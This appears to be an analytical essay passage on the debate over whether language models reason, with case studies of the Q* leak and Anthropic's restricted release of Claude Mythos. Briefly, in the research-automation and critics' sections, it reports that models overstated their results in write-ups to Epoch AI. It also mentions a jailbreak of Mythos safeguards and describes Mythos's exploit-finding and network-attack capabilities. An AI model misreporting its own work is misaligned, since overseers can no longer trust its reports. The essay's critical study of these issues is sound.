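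In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, which ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line, whereas a program that only considered the next word might be expected to look for a rhyme at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". They repeated the insertion with 25 poems, and the model ended on the chosen word in about 70% of cases.

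The intervention makes this good evidence. Observation alone would not have shown whether the early "rabbit" activity affected the line or was only a by-product. The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose the early words to suit a later one, which is a simple form of planning.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features computed the approximate size of the answer, another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned a way of adding but described it incorrectly. The result counts against the view that models only repeat text, and also against trusting what models write about themselves.

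The method has serious limits. The researchers wrote that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their substitute model only approximates the original model and leaves much of its computation unexplained, including how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Planning the end of one line of verse is also very different from planning to deceive somebody.

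The strongest contrary study is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests whether models learn how the world works or only a collection of shortcuts. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it was very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. If the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, the force should have grown with the two masses and fallen with the square of the distance. Instead, the formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. Large commercial models, whose training text certainly covered Newton, also failed to apply the law when the researchers gave them examples of the forces.

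One reply is that predicting an orbit does not require the law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and training a model only on positions does little to push it beyond Kepler's kind of description. This reply fits the first experiment better than the second, in which the commercial models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Still, neither experiment shows that models contain no useful structure. Vafa's results suggest that a model can have reliable methods for some problems and shortcuts for others, and that an observer cannot tell from good predictions which it is using. This would explain why the same system can solve a very hard problem and then fail at one that looks easier.

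### Reasoning puzzles in 2025 and open problems in 2026

Hanna and Bender wrote in 2023 that language models have no ability to reason. Gebru had made a related point in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), saying that a parrot may impress people with coherent sentences but "is really just repeating things".

As late as June 2025, their side could cite a prominent experiment. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers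 supplied the method in the prompt.

Alex Lawsen replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Listing tens of thousands of moves exceeds the length of answer a model may give, and models that failed to list the moves could write a short program that generated them. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Lawsen's reply does not explain every failure, because some came well before the length limit. But a person who makes a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves can usually still reason, and the experiment tested the ability to carry out many steps without error as much as the ability to reason.

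Open mathematical problems are a better test, because a solution nobody had found cannot have been in the training data. Outsiders can know this without seeing the data, which avoids the difficulty Hanna and Bender raised about OpenAI's secrecy.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain problems. Suppose a party host wants to split the guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Finding the best split is extremely slow for a large party, but a method from the 1990s quickly finds one that separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist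 Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Seven weeks later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebra that had been open since the late 1970s. It can be explained with a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each combines about 2.4 quintillion products; the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the new theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as the tables grow. Lance Fortnow (2026), who studies such questions, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity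 result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*.

Both results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and her co-authors argued that a model's text seems to make sense because readers habitually assume that somebody meant it. Although this habit can make a bad essay look thoughtful, it has no effect on whether a false proof passes the checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much less work than judging the proof.

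An OpenAI model also solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used one of his company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. In *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, Kakaes describes a language model that found a long-sought structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

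A critic might say that the models only recombine what people have written, and there is some truth in this. Scientific American traced the research behind the Navier–Stokes result to an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had taken up about a year earlier with the help of Anthropic's models. But human mathematicians also start from other people's methods, and nobody concludes from this that they only repeat what they have read. A critic could also point out that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents on the problem, so the achievement belongs to a large system and the people who directed it. That is a fair objection to giving one model all the credit, but it doesn't show that programs built from language models cannot reason.

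The claim could still be true if reasoning required consciousness, or knowing what one's words refer to. A program's proof of VP ≠ VNP would then not count as reasoning, however good it was. But a program that cannot reason in that sense could still design a drug or break into a bank, so customers and regulators could no longer learn from the claim what the program can do.

### Paid work and research

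Unlike most work, mathematics has answers that a computer can check, which makes it unusually favourable to AI and also makes reward training easier.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes skilled people, and the tasks are mostly in software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can be trusted to do them unsupervised.

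The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary employment. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, roughly twice the score of the next best models in the company's comparison. The comparison to a Magic 8 Ball therefore fails, since a toy with stock answers could not complete two-fifths of these projects to a professional standard. But the model's work was still worse than the professional's on nearly three in five.

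In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported a more striking failure. It asked models to invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

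The overstatement should worry a buyer more than the low scores. A manager can plan around a model that does poorly but reports its results accurately. If the report is also wrong, she has to repeat much of the work to find out, and a fluent report gives her less reason to check. Whisper's invented sentences posed the same problem for doctors in 2023, on a smaller scale.

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models to find counterexamples and attempt proofs, and sees no reason why a machine may prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. But in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) writes that the models "still need considerable supervision". When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake. He then reads the argument critically himself, even if the other models find no mistake.

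Even a correct proof may teach people little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript but found it very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to "extract any human understanding" from it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme case. According to Cutts's *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), Alpöge produced it with Claude and announced the result in a four-page brief because the AI's own draft ran to 250,000 pages of what he considered "slop". Mathematicians now have to deal with true but nearly unreadable text, as well as the readable but possibly false text that Bender and her co-authors worried about in 2021.

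### The critics' position in 2026

Bender has not softened her view. In May 2026, after AI companies had again described their products as potentially dangerous to humanity, she told the BBC that this was "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In August she and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to Sam Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived. Bender and colleagues summarise the episode as an attack on claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". But claims that models are conscious are easier to attack than claims that they are competent. Someone can doubt that a model is conscious, as most safety researchers do, and still accept that it has proved a theorem.

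Gebru has criticised how companies develop and describe their products. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she complained that a "corporate-driven agenda" had led people to pretend they had all the data, resources and chips in the world, and said "you cannot innovate that way". The proofs released later that year are evidence against that last remark, since OpenAI got its Navier–Stokes result by running thousands of agents at once, though they do not show that the result was worth the resources.

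On 1 October, three weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that industry leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Both descriptions can fit the same product. Claude Fable 5 was unreliable when it overstated its research results to Epoch AI, and nobody has built an all-knowing system. But "faulty" alone is now a poor description of programs that settle questions specialists had failed to answer for forty years. Gebru set a better standard in 2022, when she said "let's describe them" about the abilities of language models.

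Other critics have begun to revise the image of the parrot. In a close reading of the passage it comes from, Salvaggio (2026) calls it an "increasingly contested analogy" and notes that both Bender and Mitchell published updates on it that year. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio moves away from the parrot as a description of agentic systems and prefers "stochastic flocks" for groups of models that work together, as in Anthropic's coding tool. The change is sensible because, although such a system still includes models that produce one word at a time, what it can do depends on the whole arrangement of models, tools and checks.

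Bender's older objection to treating "AI" as a single technology has also held up. She repeats it in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A headline that "AI" has proved the Riemann hypothesis may lead a hospital manager to trust an unrelated transcription program. The proof is real, but it isn't evidence that the program's transcripts are accurate.

The dispute over meaning remains open, and more proofs are unlikely to close it, because people can agree about everything the models do and still disagree about what understanding is. Bender debated the question in public with Sébastien Bubeck, who led the "Sparks" paper and had since moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* framed the choice as one between real understanding and calculations that simulate it. People who think understanding means using information well in new situations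 will say that the best models understand a good deal of mathematics, while those who think it requires contact with the things words refer to will say that the models understand none of it, or only the parts that refer to nothing physical.

### From capability to extinction

If language models can reason, warnings about their successors can't be dismissed as fantasies about text generators, though they may still be wrong. A system that proves theorems will destroy humanity only if it also acquires or receives a destructive aim, people fail to contain it, and the damage is so great that humanity never recovers.

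An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the other steps. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become capable enough to be a threat. If it does, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have a destructive aim, a 30% chance that containment will then fail, and a 10% chance that the result will be extinction. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of extinction. If the proofs of 2026 raise her first figure from 50% to 95% and change nothing else, the total nearly doubles to 0.57%, which is still far below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

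A safety researcher would object to holding the other figures fixed, because a more capable system is probably harder to contain and better at finding a way to kill people if it has a reason to. If she also raised the chance of failed containment to 60% and the chance that extinction follows to 30%, the total would be about 3.4%. But she would need evidence for those changes, and a proof about permanents provides very little. Experiments on whether models resist correction or evade their monitors would be more useful. So would a realistic account of how an AI could kill everyone, though Marcus says he has never seen one.

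## Two cases: the Q* report and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Most extinction warnings concern systems that nobody has built, so critics and safety researchers can argue about them for years without settling the matter. Two episodes are easier to judge because each involved a particular system. In November 2023, Reuters reported that researchers at OpenAI had warned their board about a discovery called Q*. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying it was dangerously good at breaking into computers. Critics suspected hype both times, and some of the evidence they lacked has since become public.

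### The letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 with little explanation. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he had his job back by late the following Tuesday.

The next day Reuters offered a partial explanation. In the version TechCentral carried, two people familiar with the matter said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery, which they reportedly thought could threaten humanity. The letter was one of a longer list of grievances, which included a worry that OpenAI was selling its advances before it understood their consequences.

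The system's reported achievement was modest. One of the sources said that Q* (pronounced Q-star), given vast computing resources, had solved some school-level math problems. Researchers were excited because language models were then unreliable at problems with a single right answer, and a method that worked on easy ones might later work on harder ones. Some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI.

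Outsiders could check almost none of this. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its writers did not reply to questions. The sources did not specify what danger it described, and Reuters could not verify what Q* could do. An earlier version of the report, carried by NDTV, said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), saying that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. The version in TechCentral drops the claim and includes a similar denial.

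A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that OpenAI's research progress played no role in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that The Verge had one anonymous source and Reuters had two, and that a reader could believe any of the reports without believing that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in AGI. Two people who knew the project told The Atlantic that it existed but doubted it was impressive enough to cause existential dread.

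In March 2024 OpenAI summarised the findings of a law firm it had hired to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. The summary is the company's own, but it is consistent with the statement by The Verge's source that Q* was not the reason.

### How the press and the critics took it

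Some outlets exaggerated the story when they repeated it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s 'superintelligent' AI leap nearly caused the company to collapse* put superintelligence in the headline of a story about school mathematics. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* wrote that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him releasing a "humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had not reported that, and the article's own headline contradicted it. Reuters had also added to the confusion by treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing in an earlier version of its story. Fortune's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) was more careful, attributing the claims to Reuters and writing only that the discovery "may have contributed" to Altman's removal.

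Bender ended her thread to journalists by asking them to bring "a heavy dose of skepticism" to every claim by people working on AI. She wrote that having a lot of computing power or venture capital did not put anyone's claims beyond challenge. She suggested other stories, such as whose data companies were taking and who had no way to contest an automated decision. "Please don't get distracted by the dazzling 'existential risk' hype," she added. One reader, Sophie Schmieg, mocked the idea of a program trained on nearly all human knowledge that still struggled with school sums. "We build accidental calculators all the time," she wrote. Another reader called the whole "soap opera" public relations.

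Bender's advice was good. A journalist who followed it would have asked who had seen the letter and what it said, and would have had a much smaller story. The public relations theory is less convincing, because researchers do not usually advertise a product in a private letter to the people who can stop it. Somebody might still have leaked the letter for publicity, but OpenAI then played the story down. Schmieg's joke missed the reason for the excitement, which was that Q*, unlike a calculator, had apparently learned how to solve a problem without a programmer giving it the method.

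### From Q* to o1

Technical commentators mostly guessed what Q* was from its name, and a common guess was that it combined Q-learning with A*. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. A* is a method for finding the shortest route on a map. It adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the route with the lowest total next.

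A program that combined them could treat each line of a mathematical solution as a step on a route. Suppose it has three candidates for the next line and estimates their chances of leading to the right answer at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It continues from the first. If the estimate for that path has fallen to 0.15 two lines later, it goes back and tries the second.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that Q* was something similar, with one model scoring each step of another's reasoning. OpenAI had already published work of this kind. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, described a model that graded solutions line by line. They used it to pick the best of many attempts and solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. The paper came out six months before the leak and was better public evidence that such methods worked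 than anything in the reports about Q*.

When The Verge asked Altman about Q* at the end of November, he answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." His answer suggested that something real had leaked but did not confirm any description of it. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, which the press identified as Strawberry.

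OpenAI used reward training to teach o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. With one attempt at each problem on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. OpenAI did not mention Q* in its announcement, so the connection depends on Reuters' sources. If they were right, the advance was real and important, since developers later used this kind of training in the models that solved open problems in 2026. In that case, the anonymous researchers who were excited by school mathematics made a better forecast than the people who laughed at them.

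The claim of danger has fared worse. Nobody has published the letter or said what threat it described. OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk on its own scale, and the model's release caused no catastrophe. If the researchers predicted that the first such product would be catastrophic, they were wrong, but they may have been worried about where the method would lead in ten years.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

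When Anthropic restricted Mythos, a commenter on Marcus's newsletter asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI "saying something similar about GPT2". OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Instead, it published a version with 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters.

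The announcement was fairly restrained. OpenAI reported that on familiar topics the model produced reasonable text about half the time, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It did not say that GPT-2 endangered humanity. Two of the signers, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

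People still accused OpenAI of seeking hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that withholding the model might be correct but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". The model was a real advance, whether or not it was dangerous. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an article about the accusations by a former OpenAI intern, describes his shock at the model's story about English-speaking unicorns. He had spent late 2016 searching a dialogue program's output for one plausible sentence.

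OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, by August the company had found no malicious use of the versions already out and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. It released the full version in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that others had already published larger models and said the company had kept to its plan mainly to provide a test case of a staged release.

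The delay might have prevented some misuse, so the lack of misuse does not show that the warning was false. But the replications make it less likely that the delay prevented any, since anyone determined to misuse such a model could have tried to build one or obtain a copy. OpenAI also gave outsiders no measurement to compare with later events. It named some plausible harms but did not say how much easier GPT-2 would make them, or for whom.

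### Anthropic's evidence about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

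In a longer post on the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They had previously asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

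The researchers could describe very few of the flaws, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the one the company held in April. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic had a document, not whether the flaw it describes was serious.

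The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, if this held for the rest, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of slightly less serious ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* focused on the 198 reviews and pointed out that Anthropic is keen to sell to big companies and governments. A random sample of 198 would be large enough for a decent estimate, but the researchers had sent the most severe findings to the contractors first, so the sample may not have resembled the rest.

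### Khlaaf's criticism and the outside tests

Heidy Khlaaf, who had argued in 2023 that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering but not its methods, was by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. Channel 4 ran an interview with her under a headline saying that concerns about Mythos lay in its "purposely vague language". Bender and colleagues recommended the interview to readers alarmed by talk of an AI apocalypse.

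In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she complained that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. She added that the restriction let Anthropic present its refusal to release the model as a favour to the public, when in her view it only made the company's claims harder for outside experts to check. A commentator named Ajder disagreed in the same article. He thought the claims were substantial and did not see the restriction as "security theatre".

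The missing comparison mattered because security engineers already had programs that search code for flaws, including some that use AI. If those could have found most of what Mythos found, the model was less of a turning point. The missing error rate also mattered, because a tool that reports 1,000 flaws of which 50 are real wastes much of its users' time. Carlini and colleagues had given reassuring figures only for certain kinds of flaw that software can confirm automatically.

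Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collected several comparisons by other sceptics. The head of the AI company Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when his company ran the flaws Anthropic had highlighted through them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the testers already knew where to look, and a model that can explain a flaw it is shown may not be able to find it unaided. Newport also quoted Philo Groves, who noted that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features turned off. This limits what the figure of 181 means for ordinary users, but it does not affect the comparison with the earlier model.

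Khlaaf was right that most experts could not test the model, but the British government could. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The institute also explained that the simulation was too easy, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

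Anthropic also gave an error rate that month. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real, a false-positive rate of 9.4%. But the checkers confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the same share holds for all 6,202 flaws with those ratings, about 3,900 are serious. This supports the claim of "thousands", although the model overrated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws checked.

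### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together. Exploiting a weakness means building something that uses it to do what the software's owner does not want.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and drew a trend through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch, some people had thought the two models equal because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several older tests had become too easy to show a difference between them.

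Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had built one and supported the development of two others, so those three are not entirely independent of the company. The fourth was the British institute's simulated networks, where Mythos Preview also did best, so Anthropic's involvement is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch noted that spending on the search had also risen sharply, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million in credits. If an older model would find 300 flaws instead of 100 with three times the money, most of a 262% increase would come from the extra spending. Separating the effects of the model and the money would require testing the new model and an older one on the same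 code with the same budget, and Epoch knew of no suitable public test.

The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closest to one. Its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools had. But such heavily inspected code may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Neither comparison controls for how hard people looked.

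Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was probably better than older models at judging how serious a flaw was and at avoiding false alarms, which would save the people who check its reports a lot of work, and that its abilities "aren't just 'hype'". That same month, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch's review supports his complaint that the press had repeated a stronger claim than the evidence allowed, but not such a flat denial.

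Anthropic's own account of its motives fits the review quite well. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, the ability in which Epoch found a clear jump. The April announcement had given at least as much prominence to the model's ability to find flaws. If "vague language" means failing to separate a well-supported claim from a doubtful one, Khlaaf's description was accurate.

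### The record after five months

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws when the project was nearly five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but had entered only 2,736 in the list. Developers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates.

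Garrity thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's claim, which by then was that 91.4% of its findings were real. His comparison is too harsh, because withdrawals and duplicates make up 55% of the findings with a final result but only 9% of the whole list, and developers had not yet dealt with most of the rest. The true error rate could be close to the 8.6% implied by Anthropic's figure, or much higher.

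His figures on severity are more damaging. Of the flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's ratings almost nine times in ten. Maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while its list showed 202. He still considered such tools "incredibly valuable". VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

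The slow repairs support Anthropic's case for giving defenders a head start, because an attacker with a similar model could find the flaws that developers haven't fixed. They also show that the model had not done much to make software safer by the end of the summer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But he thought policymakers' alarm went beyond what people knew about how its abilities would work in practice.

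### Telling a warning from an advertisement

The Mythos announcement probably did help Anthropic find customers. Companies and governments around the world were "clamoring" for such models to see what attackers would soon have, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). After the free credits ran out, Anthropic's partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This is better evidence for the advertising argument than the investment that followed the pause letter, because the warning and the product were about the same ability. But it does not show that talk of extinction sells chatbots, since a bank that hears about a new way to break into banks has a practical reason to buy a tool that finds the weaknesses.

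The warning also had costs. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales before it released a Mythos-class model with safeguards in June. Days later the US government put export controls on the new models, and Anthropic shut down access to them, as Techdirt reported. The government acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. By October Anthropic was again offering its strongest models to security professionals it had vetted.

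Marcus thought Mythos was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, but he praised the company's restraint. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend who said it was impossible to separate "justified panic from mere advertising" and that governments therefore had to oversee AI. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, was also unsure, and put the odds at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

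The friend's conclusion about oversight is sensible, but "impossible" overstates how hard it is to tell whether a warning is accurate. Suppose a minister thinks an alarming announcement is as likely to be exaggerated as accurate. If the company would be equally likely to restrict its model in either case, the restriction leaves her estimate at 50%. She then has a government laboratory test the claim, and expects accurate claims to pass nine times in ten and exaggerated ones twice in ten (these numbers are invented). If the claim passes, the chance it is accurate rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

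For a test like that, she needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim that Mythos turns known flaws in Firefox into working attacks far more often than Anthropic's previous model was specific enough, but the claim that Q* "could threaten humanity" was not, at least without the letter. She also needs access for testers whom the company does not pay, a comparison with older tools on the same budget, and a count of every finding, including the false and trivial ones. Anthropic provided some of this within two months, but its public list was still incomplete and inconsistent at the end of the summer. OpenAI provided none of it for Q*, although it had not made the claim, and a company cannot reasonably publish tests of every rumour about its research.

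She still could not tell from this why a company issued a warning, since an accurate warning can also be a sales pitch. To work out the reason, she would need to know what the company had decided before it saw the results. If Anthropic had published a rule in advance to restrict any model that completed the British institute's simulated attack, the restriction would have followed from the test whether or not it made good publicity. She could also look at warnings that a company had nothing to gain from, or use legal powers to obtain the internal messages in which its staff discussed what to announce.

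## Whether talk of rogue AI shifts blame away from companies

A company can gain from frightening talk about its AI even if the talk sells nothing, because people who blame a machine for some damage may not ask who built it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors warned of this in 2023, writing that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems. Ringer made a similar point in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers. Ringer writes that the companies want people to believe their tools may set out to destroy humanity "of their own volition", and that this hides the people at those companies who are making "deliberate decisions to disempower other humans". Ringer's main example is a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Its title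 refers to a "misalignment of AI", but the text is about companies that rush out solutions to famous problems to show off their products.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, makes a similar complaint about chief executives such as Altman and Amodei. He writes that they agree their technology poses an existential threat but talk as if they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger".

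### Human verbs for software

Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, notes that people now anthropomorphize AI models (attribute human qualities to them), describing them as escaping, like prisoners, and as hallucinating when they could simply say that the models malfunction. He thinks this language is convenient for the companies because, if the public believes that AI agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates".

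Bender describes AI systems as automation, which keeps the people responsible for them in the description. Suppose an AI agent at a hospital deletes patients' records. Readers told that the agent "decided" to delete them will wonder what it was after and whether it will do it again. If they are told instead that the hospital gave an untested program permission to delete records, they will ask who gave the permission. Both descriptions may be true, but the first omits everyone a patient could sue.

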